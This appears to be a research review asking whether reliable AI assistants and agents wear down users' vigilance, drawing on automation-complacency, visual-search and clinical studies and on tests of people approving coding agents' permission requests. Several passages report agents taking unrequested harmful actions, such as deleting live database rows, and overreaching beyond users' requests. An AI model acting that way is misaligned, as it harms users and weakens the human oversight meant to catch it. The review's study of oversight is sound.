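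In every study by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model forecast more accurately than the humans. Yet people who had seen it perform, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had also seen it beat a human. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. If users reacted to AI assistants this way, small errors could lead them to give up an assistant that is more accurate than they are. For example, a user who errs in 5% of tasks would make two and a half times as many errors after giving up an assistant that errs in 2%.

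But these participants had to accept the model's forecasts for all ten students or for none. Someone with an AI assistant can keep using it and check more, and the argument for small errors depends on her doing this. Dislike of AI also seems weaker than the term "algorithm aversion" implies. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments and found that consumers were slightly averse to AI on average, though this varied a good deal with the context. MIT Sloan describes another analysis, of more than 160 studies, in which people preferred AI to humans when they thought it was more capable and the task did not call for personal treatment. But both analyses cover general preferences, not what people do after watching a machine fail.

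The bids in the diagram experiment are some evidence that participants trusted the tool too little. If they had expected it to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, and had cared only about the money, they would have bid about $0.45 after one failure in ten, $0.35 after three and $0.25 after five. They bid less in every case, and the gap was largest for the most reliable tool. Between one failure and five, their bids fell by only 6 cents, while the tool's value fell by 20. But participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, so low bids may reflect doubts about their own skill or reluctance to do the work.

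The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues comes closest to directly comparing an AI assistant with a person. As Dietvorst and colleagues would predict, errors reduced reliance on the AI more. People followed the AI 90% of the time after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one, while they followed human advisers 51% and 45% of the time. But reliance on the AI started so high that even after a mixed record, people followed it about as often as a human adviser with a perfect one.

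## How often do people miss rare failures when they monitor machines?

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how people miss things they are watching for. Their experiments have varied how long people keep watch, how many other tasks they have, how rare the failures are and how reliable the machine is. Only the experiments on reliability directly test whether a more reliable machine makes its user less vigilant, but the others help explain why people miss failures.

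### The first half hour

Norman Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, grew out of work for the Royal Air Force. For two hours, a person watched a pointer move around a blank dial in one-second steps. About twelve times every half hour, the pointer made a double jump, which the person had to report. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% after the first 30 minutes and then declined more gradually, a pattern researchers call the *vigilance decrement*.

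Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work for this limit on vigilance, which holds whether or not the machine has a good record. It applies most clearly to someone who watches an agent continuously. The office manager approved a few requests a day between other jobs and never had to keep watch for half an hour at a stretch.

### Steady and unsteady machines

The most cited experiments on automation complacency asked people to supervise a machine. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version in which 24 adults used a simple flight simulation. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks while software monitored four gauges and corrected most abnormal readings. If the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the reading and press a key.

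Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. For some participants, the software always caught 14 of them, leaving two for the person to catch. For others, it always caught nine, leaving seven. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the software was not completely reliable.

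Parasuraman and colleagues expected people to form a fixed view early of a machine that always behaved the same way, and to stop questioning it. As they predicted, people with the alternating software caught a larger share of its failures than people with steady software from the second block onwards. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate in the steady groups stayed low. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the steady groups improved but did not catch up. Everyone had done about equally well when watching the gauges without help, so the difference did not come from ability.

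This is strong evidence that a machine's behaviour affects vigilance, but it has more to do with the machine's consistency than its reliability. Participants whose software always left them two failures in ten minutes caught about the same share as those whose software always left them seven. Parasuraman and colleagues called this somewhat surprising. If seeing errors were enough to keep people alert, the group that faced seven should have done better. However, with only 24 participants spread over the patterns, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

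The design may also have kept participants from learning that they had missed failures. The pointer jumped back to the centre when a participant caught a failure, but if nobody responded, the software corrected the fault after ten seconds and the "OK" light stayed on throughout. A participant who wasn't looking at the gauges could therefore miss most of the failures and still believe that the software was working well.

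Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in total, each of whom completed four half-hour sessions. People again detected substantially fewer failures when the software's reliability stayed constant, and the gap appeared after about 20 minutes. But when watching the gauges was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability stayed constant. The low detection rates therefore depended on the added joystick and fuel tasks as well as on the software.

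### Experiments that changed reliability

May and colleagues varied the machine's reliability in another experiment in 1993. People caught a larger share of the failures when the machine was less reliable, which is consistent with the concern that reliable AI assistants erode vigilance. But even with an unreliable machine, they caught a smaller share than people who did the whole monitoring task by hand. The drop in detection therefore seems to come partly from using a machine at all and partly from its reliability.

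In these experiments the machines failed far more often than a good AI assistant does. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested a rarer failure by having the automation fail only once in a session. People were more likely to miss the failure if it came late, at least when the monitoring task was complex. The study varied the timing of the failure and the difficulty of the task, not the reliability of the machine, so it extends Mackworth's finding to automation but provides little evidence about how a more reliable machine would affect vigilance.

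In two studies reported in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) varied a system's reliability and included very rare failures. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether participants would notice a single automation failure over three sessions. As reliability rose, participants trusted the system more and monitored it less well. Their monitoring also worsened with experience.

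These are the clearest signs of erosion in the monitoring experiments. A short attention span could explain a decline within one session, but the decline with experience suggests that people also learned to watch less. Bailey's doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (2004), appears to report the same two studies. Bailey found that people who trusted the system more monitored it worse overall, and that the complexity of the monitoring task was among the strongest influences on performance. Trust and performance both changed with reliability, so the link between them does not prove that trust caused the lapses.

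When a machine becomes more reliable, its operator can monitor it less well without missing more failures. Suppose its error rate falls from 12.5% to 1%. Even if the operator then catches no failures, she will miss more than before only if she had been catching more than 92% of them. In the 1992 experiment, people using software with a steady 12.5% error rate caught far less than 92% of its failures.

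### Why people miss rare targets

People searching for a target tend to miss it more often when targets are rare. This *prevalence effect* also occurs when no machine is helping them. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for targets in artificial images of baggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

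Reading medical images resembles checking an assistant's work more closely than watching Mackworth's clock does. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments mostly use signals that vanish quickly, while a radiologist's image stays on the screen until she moves on. A draft or a request for approval also stays available, so a reader who misses an error had time to look for it.

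Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, distinguishes several ways in which this can happen. Suppose that each output gives the user some impression of how wrong it looks. Correct outputs score 0 on average and errors score higher, by an amount called *d′*, which measures her ability to tell the two apart. The scores vary around these averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. She calls an output an error if its score is above a threshold *t*. Then

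miss rate = Φ(*t* − *d′*)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*t*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*, and a false alarm is a correct output that she calls an error. The table starts with a user whose *d′* is 2 and whose threshold is 1, and shows three changes that each raise her miss rate to about 50%.

| What changes | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% | 16% |
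| Her threshold rises from 1 to 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Her ability falls from 2 to 1 | 50% | 16% |
| She stops before reaching the doubtful part in 40% of outputs | 50% | 10% |

We can't distinguish these causes from the miss rate alone, but counting false alarms can help. A user who has raised her threshold can still tell good outputs from bad as well as before, but she demands more evidence before objecting, so she also raises fewer false alarms. If she has lost ability, she misses more errors without that reduction in false alarms.

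A higher threshold can make sense when errors are rare. If ten outputs in a thousand are wrong, raising the threshold in this example misses 3.4 more errors but avoids about 135 false alarms. The higher threshold is better unless a missed error does more than about 39 times as much harm as a false alarm. The office manager would be wrong to use the same threshold for deletions as for file names.

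Stopping early is a separate problem, because a person can't weigh evidence she never looks at. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes eye-tracking studies in which people looked at fewer objects per image when targets were rarer, and decided more quickly that nothing was there. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, some of this may be a motor habit, because a person who gives the same answer hundreds of times in a row starts to give it too fast. The office manager had the same problem if her finger was on the "approve" button before she had finished reading.

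### What changes when targets become rare

The largest synthesis of this research, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), suggests that people miss rare targets mainly because their threshold for reporting one rises. It combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which 1% to 30% of trials contained a target with searches in which 40% to 60% did. When targets were rare, people's thresholds were 1.8 standard deviations higher, a very large effect. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change reliably, and the estimated difference of 0.13 standard deviations could be due to chance.

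These figures suggest that people who miss rare targets could often have recognised them. But the estimated threshold shift is probably too large, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. The researchers also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because those comparisons lacked the necessary data. Most of the low-prevalence searches had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, so the synthesis provides little evidence about errors that occur once in a thousand outputs.

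People's thresholds shifted by about one standard deviation more when they learned after each trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues' explanation is that when targets are rare, searchers are repeatedly told they were right to report nothing, and so learn to expect nothing. They also describe two recent lines of work, on road hazards and on cancerous blood cells, in which rare targets raised people's thresholds only when they got feedback.

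Accurate feedback can make users of a reliable assistant less alert by showing them that errors are rare, even though error feedback is often thought to keep users alert. In the experiments with AI advisers, an adviser's perfect record likewise increased reliance only when participants learned the correct answers. A user who seldom finds out whether the assistant was right may therefore raise her threshold for flagging an error less than a participant in a laboratory would. Caruso and colleagues make a similar point about applied searches in general, where people often get no immediate feedback.

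### Do trained screeners do better?

Breast cancer screening is a natural test, because radiologists in North America find only three or four cancers for every thousand women they screen. In an experiment reported in 2013, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary workload over nine months, too few to make cancer noticeably more common. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read only those hundred cases, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12%.

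The cancers were the same, so this is much better evidence about the effect of rarity than a comparison of different cases would be. But rarity was not the only difference, because the radiologists in the later session also knew they were in a study rather than doing their normal job.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a far higher miss rate of 95% for airport baggage screeners. That number comes from news reports of undercover tests at American airports, in which investigators tried to get banned items through checkpoints. The tests show that security was poor, but they don't show that rarity was the cause, because they covered the whole checkpoint rather than only the X-ray search and had no comparison in which banned items were common.

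Better-controlled work still finds the effect in professionals. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a January 2026 paper, lists airport screeners and radiologists among those who miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and says drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare. In the synthesis by Caruso and colleagues, the shift in professionals' thresholds did not differ reliably from the shift in novices'. Expertise may help people catch more errors overall, but it does not seem to protect them from the effect of rarity.

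### When the machine does more of the job

A machine can also leave its user less prepared for a failure by doing more of the work, even if it is no more reliable. The *degree of automation* is researchers' term for how much of the work a machine does. Medical software, for example, might point out an abnormal symptom, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or give the treatment itself, and each step leaves the doctor less to do. An AI agent has a higher degree of automation than a chatbot that only answers questions.

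In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They ranked the systems within each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how closely this order matched the order of people's performance. The score runs from −1, when more automation always goes with worse performance, to +1, when it always goes with better performance.

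The average score was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. More automation also tended to go with lower *situation awareness*, a person's knowledge of what the system is doing (−0.29). The drawbacks seemed most likely to appear when the machine went from helping people understand a situation to choosing what to do about it. Wickens and his colleagues call this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder.

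The scores use only the order of results, so they don't show how much worse people performed after a breakdown. They also measure how well people took over, not whether they noticed the failure. An operator who sees at once that the autopilot has failed may still fly badly. The main limitation is that the meta-analysis examined the degree of automation, not its reliability. It suggests that handing over decisions makes failures harder to deal with, but it can't show whether people handle failures worse when a system fails less often.

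Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the trade-off holds outside the laboratory. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) describes their experiment with professional operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computer system helped the operators test the plant's pressure relief system, with four levels of support ranging from none to extensive. With more support, the crews were no worse at dealing with a valve that failed to close, and their situation awareness improved on the researchers' own measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

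In a 2018 exchange with the engineer David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning had already given a more general reason for doubt. They argued that complex technical systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can predict from simple experiments. If so, results from a desktop simulation may not carry over to a control room, even if they replicate consistently.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the valve was part of the plant, while the computer support worked throughout. Working support might well help people handle a fault somewhere else. A test of the trade-off would have required the support itself to break down or give wrong advice. The study they were responding to also did not measure routine performance, which is half of the supposed trade-off.

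They also objected that the study, with eight crews in each condition, might have been too small to detect a difference. Its measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, but an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The operators' ratings of their own experience did fit the lumberjack model.

The point about the valve seems decisive for AI assistants. The office manager's problem was an error by the agent that was supposed to help her, rather than a fault in the filing cabinet. But the reply does not show that the trade-off exists in real control rooms. Wickens and colleagues concede that their 18 experiments included few real operators in realistic settings, and regard the question as open.

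### How large is the effect?

The miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, but targets were also fifty times rarer, so people would miss fewer targets in total across the same number of images. The table applies the measured miss rates to a thousand images.

| Search | Targets per 1,000 images | Miss rate | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial baggage, common targets | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| Artificial baggage, rare targets | 10 | 30% | 3 |
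| Mammograms, common cancers | 500 | 12% | 60 |
| Mammograms, rare cancers | 3 to 4 | 30% | about 1 |

If people had kept missing only 7% of the rare targets in the baggage images, they would have missed 0.7 targets instead of 3. The extra misses therefore offset about 7% of the gain. For the mammograms, they offset about 1%.

These offsets are small partly because the fall in prevalence was so large. An assistant is more likely to improve in smaller steps, such as from a 5% error rate to 1%. If the user's miss rate doubled over that step, the offset would be 25%. If it rose more than fourfold, from 7% to 30%, as it did for the baggage images over a much larger step, the offset would be about 82%. Even then, the user would miss slightly fewer errors than before.

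None of these experiments shows that greater reliability alone led people to miss a larger number of failures. The 1992 flight simulation comes closest. The alternating software failed an average of 4.5 times per block, so a user who caught 80% of the failures would have missed 0.9 per block. The more reliable of the two steady versions failed only twice per block, but a user who caught fewer than 55% of those failures would have missed more than 0.9. Since detection with steady software stayed low, people may well have missed more failures with this version than with the alternating software. But the two differed in consistency as well as reliability, and between the two steady versions, people almost certainly missed fewer failures with the more reliable one.

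Total harm could still rise if an assistant made as many severe errors as before and users searched for them less carefully once minor errors became rare. There is some evidence against users becoming less careful in this way. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises later experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues added common targets to help people find rare ones, but the added targets did not help. If checking an assistant's work is similar, frequent misfiled letters would have kept the office manager looking for misfiled letters, but she might still have approved the deletion.

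## Do people catch the failures of today's AI assistants?

Many AI agents ask for permission before they act, as the office manager's did. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs programs on a developer's computer and can ask before each command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. A perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if that many were safe, so this figure alone does not show that people miss anything. A better test is to show people a dangerous request and count how many refuse it.

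### One dangerous command

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused.

An automatic check, in which an AI classifier reads each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%. Testers refused six of the 116 that the check missed, so adding their approval to it would have raised the share caught to only 89.6%. But Anthropic left safe commands out of the comparison, and a check can always catch more dangerous commands by blocking more safe ones too.

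Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Their catch rate fell by more than two thirds, but their miss rate rose by only about a seventh, from 83% to 95%, because they were already missing most of the dangerous commands early on.

These figures call for caution, partly because Anthropic published them to argue for making the automatic check the default. The testers had no stake in the code, and a developer whose own database was at risk might have read more carefully. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether people would catch a larger share if such commands were more common. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized how late the command appeared. If the testers who clicked fastest also got through the most prompts, those who saw the command late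 may have been less careful from the start.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Anthropic examined sessions its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. The assistant took a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their mode, so the gap may partly reflect different users doing different work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

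### Why do people approve without checking?

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Someone may reject a safe plan because she wants the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch failures. Still, it suggests that people read at least some of what the agent shows them.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. These developers may miss harmful actions, since a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the finished code.

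Ignorance of the danger does not seem to explain why people approve actions without close review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did so more often than those who did not know. Perhaps the heaviest users both hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working.

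Even an attentive user can't judge some permission prompts from their text alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not include enough information to judge the request, with some reports falling into both groups. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any commands. Even a user who reads the prompt carefully would have to open the script to see them.

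People can also check an agent's work and still miss what is wrong with it. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective with no visible sign. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not expose the defect, or misread evidence of it. Bainbridge's distinction between not looking and being unable to judge applies here, because more checking of the same kind would have helped little.

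### When bad requests are common

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people more like the office manager. The 113 participants had no professional software background, and each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving things like email, files and payments. Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

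Some participants approved or refused each action, and others had an AI model review the actions. A third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. People with standing rules blocked about 40% of the overreach, while those who decided on each action blocked about 60%.

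That is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. The prevalence effect might be part of the reason, since more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were bad, while Anthropic's test had a single bad command in a whole coding session. But Yan's participants had also practised on two examples of each kind of action, and they had only 18 decisions to make. Because the experiments differ in these and other ways, we can't use the gap between their results to measure the effect of rarity.

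The results for the standing rules are harder to explain by rarity or fatigue. These participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them, but they saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. The five actions that ran outside the rules were all legitimate, so overreach made up more than half of the actions the rules covered. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133. Fewer prompts and a higher share of bad ones did not make them more careful. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the cause is unknown.

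### When the AI gives wrong answers

Judging an AI's answer is different from approving its actions, because the user may have her own view, which the answer can displace. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions like those that arise when people oversee AI, such as whether an agent's plan was safe or whether a model was being deceptive. Three people answered each question in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

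Shi and colleagues compared answers people gave unaided with answers they gave using two kinds of AI help. In one, people saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet, each with a short justification. In the other, Google's model Gemini split the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident of, leaving people to edit these and complete the rest.

| AI help | Accuracy on all questions, unaided | Accuracy on all questions, with help | Accuracy where the model was wrong, unaided | Accuracy where the model was wrong, with help |
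|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | 62.5% | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Question split into parts | 62.5% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely moved because two changes nearly cancelled out. People who had help did better on questions the model got right, by 7.3 percentage points when they saw candidate answers and 11.5 when the question was split into parts. They did much worse on questions the model got wrong, which are the ones where a human overseer is needed. When the model's top candidate was wrong and another candidate was right, people picked the right one only 11% of the time in a set of questions about deception, and 16% in a set about values and emotional understanding.

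Help also lowered people's accuracy at a task they had been good at. Without it, they correctly judged 89.7% of an agent's detailed unsafe plans. With it, they correctly judged 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the kind of help, so they missed 19% or 15% of the unsafe plans instead of about 10%. The arithmetic of total harm also suggests that people who check well have the most to lose.

Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational and do not claim that the help caused the differences. They also grouped questions by the answer the model gave on its own, which could differ from the advice people saw. The results are evidence that people defer to an AI, but they don't show that a highly reliable AI makes people careless, because the models were right only about 65% of the time.

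A more accurate model could make the same degree of deference worthwhile. With candidate answers, people's accuracy fell 16.1 points where the model was wrong and rose 7.3 points where it was right. If those effects held, help would raise overall accuracy once the model was right more than about 69% of the time. With a model that was right 95% of the time, people would gain about 6 points overall, although they would still do worse where it was wrong than they would have alone. The help would then do more harm than good only if the errors it caused were much more harmful than the ones it prevented.

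Advice also does not always stop people from making corrections they would have made on their own. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, showed people a model's two likeliest answers to questions it had little confidence in. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were right. It rose by 5.3 points where the model was wrong, though that increase could be due to chance.

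### What happens when doctors get bad advice?

An influential 2023 experiment with mammograms, which predates most of the work on language models, suggested that many doctors resist wrong advice no better than online volunteers do, despite their expert knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

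Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These results don't show whether a good record lowers vigilance, because everyone started with the same ten correct suggestions and there was no comparison group that saw early mistakes.

Experience gave more protection in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers looked at 20 scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, where there was none. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of these scans unremarkable without the AI and only 23.3% with it. The most experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable with or without it. Each group had only three readers, however,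 so one unusually stubborn or suggestible person could have changed the result.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial that tested whether doctors trained to use AI would still be misled by its errors. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included critically evaluating AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

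The physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. These averages cover all six cases, but the errors were in only three. If the whole gap came from those three, the physicians given bad advice scored about 23 points lower on them. The trial shows that doctors who have taken a course in AI can still be misled by its errors, but it had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

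In these studies, the AI either had no demonstrated benefit or made errors far more often than a hospital would accept. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a more useful assistant. 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions, then saw a language model's answer with the medical texts it cited. They rated whether each text supported the model's answer and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

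In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the model was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these (64.6%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited texts supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The experiment required these physicians to rate every source, so they can't fairly be called inattentive. The problem was that a source could be about the right disease or drug without showing that the answer was correct. Chanda and colleagues argue that a system can raise average accuracy while making its remaining errors harder to catch. A user could then miss more of an assistant's errors even if she checks as carefully as ever, because the remaining ones are more convincing. This differs from the main worry, which is that reliable assistance makes users less vigilant. But the numbers are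 small, and the researchers did not control which wrong answers came with plausible citations.

The physicians in that study also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, an advantage most users of an assistant lack. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. An office manager who reads "duplicate scans" before she looks in the folder is also seeing the AI's answer first.

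### Why people stop saying "I don't know"

People can also avoid giving a wrong answer by declining to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked each participant six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them leave any question unanswered. They chose details that an AI model would probably invent, so its advice was almost always wrong.

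In one of the experiments, with 310 participants, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could consult AI answers that the researchers had saved beforehand declined 3% of the time. Those with access to the AI answers were free to ignore them, and nothing in the experiment had shown them that the AI was reliable. In a later experiment, where the answers appeared automatically, the share who declined fell from 35% to 1%.

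Across the conditions where Marcoccia and colleagues measured accuracy with no money at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. Some people with AI must therefore have given up a right answer that they knew or could have guessed. But in the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI rated theirs at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for those without it.

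Money made people somewhat more careful. In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one. With this incentive, people who had AI consulted it less and got more questions right, though they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. In one of these experiments, the incentive raised the share who declined from 2% to 8% among people with AI and from 32% to 41% among those without it. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their judgement, not their ability to use it.

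The experiments reveal little about how people treat a good assistant. Deferring to an AI that is nearly always right could be sensible. Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually correct. With only six questions, vigilance also had little time to wear down, so whatever made people defer must have been present almost from the start.

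### Worn down by use, or low from the first prompt?

An experiment has to measure how well people check at the start and again after they have used the assistant for a while to distinguish erosion from low initial vigilance. It must also vary how often the assistant errs, while keeping the amount of work the same, to show that the assistant's reliability caused any decline. The clinical studies and those by Shi, Yan and their colleagues did not do this. They compared kinds of help or advice and did not track how vigilance changed as people gained experience.

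Anthropic's test partly separates the two explanations, low initial vigilance and erosion, and it supports the first more strongly. Testers missed about 83 of every 100 dangerous commands early in a session and about 95 after 50 or more prompts. Taken at face value, low initial vigilance accounts for about seven eighths of the late misses and erosion for the rest. Low initial vigilance also fits the results on the film questions. It need not be permanent, since Jones and colleagues found that people adjusted their reliance to an AI's accuracy within a few conversations when they learned the correct answers.

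The decline during the session may be due to its length rather than to the agent's good record. By the fiftieth prompt, testers had seen more safe requests, but they had also spent longer doing repetitive work and may have wanted to finish. A fair test would give two groups the same number of prompts and let only one group see the agent make a few obvious mistakes. If that group caught more of the dangerous commands at the end, reliability would be part of the problem. If both groups did equally badly, the number of prompts would be a better explanation.

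If visible mistakes kept testers as alert as they were early in the session, the miss rate would stay at 83% instead of rising to 95%. An agent that made such mistakes would still do more harm than a more reliable one if it also made over 14% more dangerous requests. To justify using a much less reliable agent, visible mistakes would have to make people considerably more careful than they were at the start.

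However, more than a billion people use AI, and many participants will already have spent months with assistants that were usually right. Their vigilance may have eroded before researchers first measured it. If so, low vigilance at the first prompt would still be a result of reliability. To find out, researchers would need to follow people from their first use of an assistant, or compare newcomers with experienced users who do the same work.

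Wu and colleagues cite the closest thing to such a comparison, which draws on records of millions of Claude Code sessions. Compared with newcomers, experienced users more often let the agent act without asking permission, but they also interrupted it more often. They may have stopped reading individual requests and started watching the direction of the work. If so, they changed what they checked rather than simply becoming less vigilant. However, people who keep using an agent may differ from those who give up on it. The records also don't show whether the interruptions came in time to stop rare, serious mistakes.

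## Do people lose the skill to spot errors?

Months of relying on an assistant could affect both how hard a person looks for errors and whether she can recognize them. If the office manager has only stopped looking, a warning that a deletion is permanent may be enough to make her open the folder. But the warning won't help if she can't tell an original scan from a copy.

A warning is a poor way to make up for lost skill, as the signal detection formulas show. It may make a user more suspicious, which lowers her threshold for objecting. In the earlier example, lost skill raised her miss rate from 16% to 50%. To get back to 16% by lowering her threshold alone, she would have to object to half of all correct outputs.

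People learn to recognize mistakes largely by doing the work, making mistakes themselves and finding out what went wrong. Someone who hands the work to an assistant gets less of this practice and so knows less when she checks the result, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. An experienced person might lose this skill, and a newcomer might never acquire it.

### Experienced doctors without their AI

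The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres then used the software only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

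In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before they started using AI and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, though its true size could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

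Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% when they worked unaided before it was introduced. If the AI caused the decline, the offset was above 100%, because the change in the doctors' behaviour reduced detections by more than the software increased them. But this difference could be due to chance. There was also no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths. In unaided examinations, they found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and cancer in six patients before the software was introduced and eight after.

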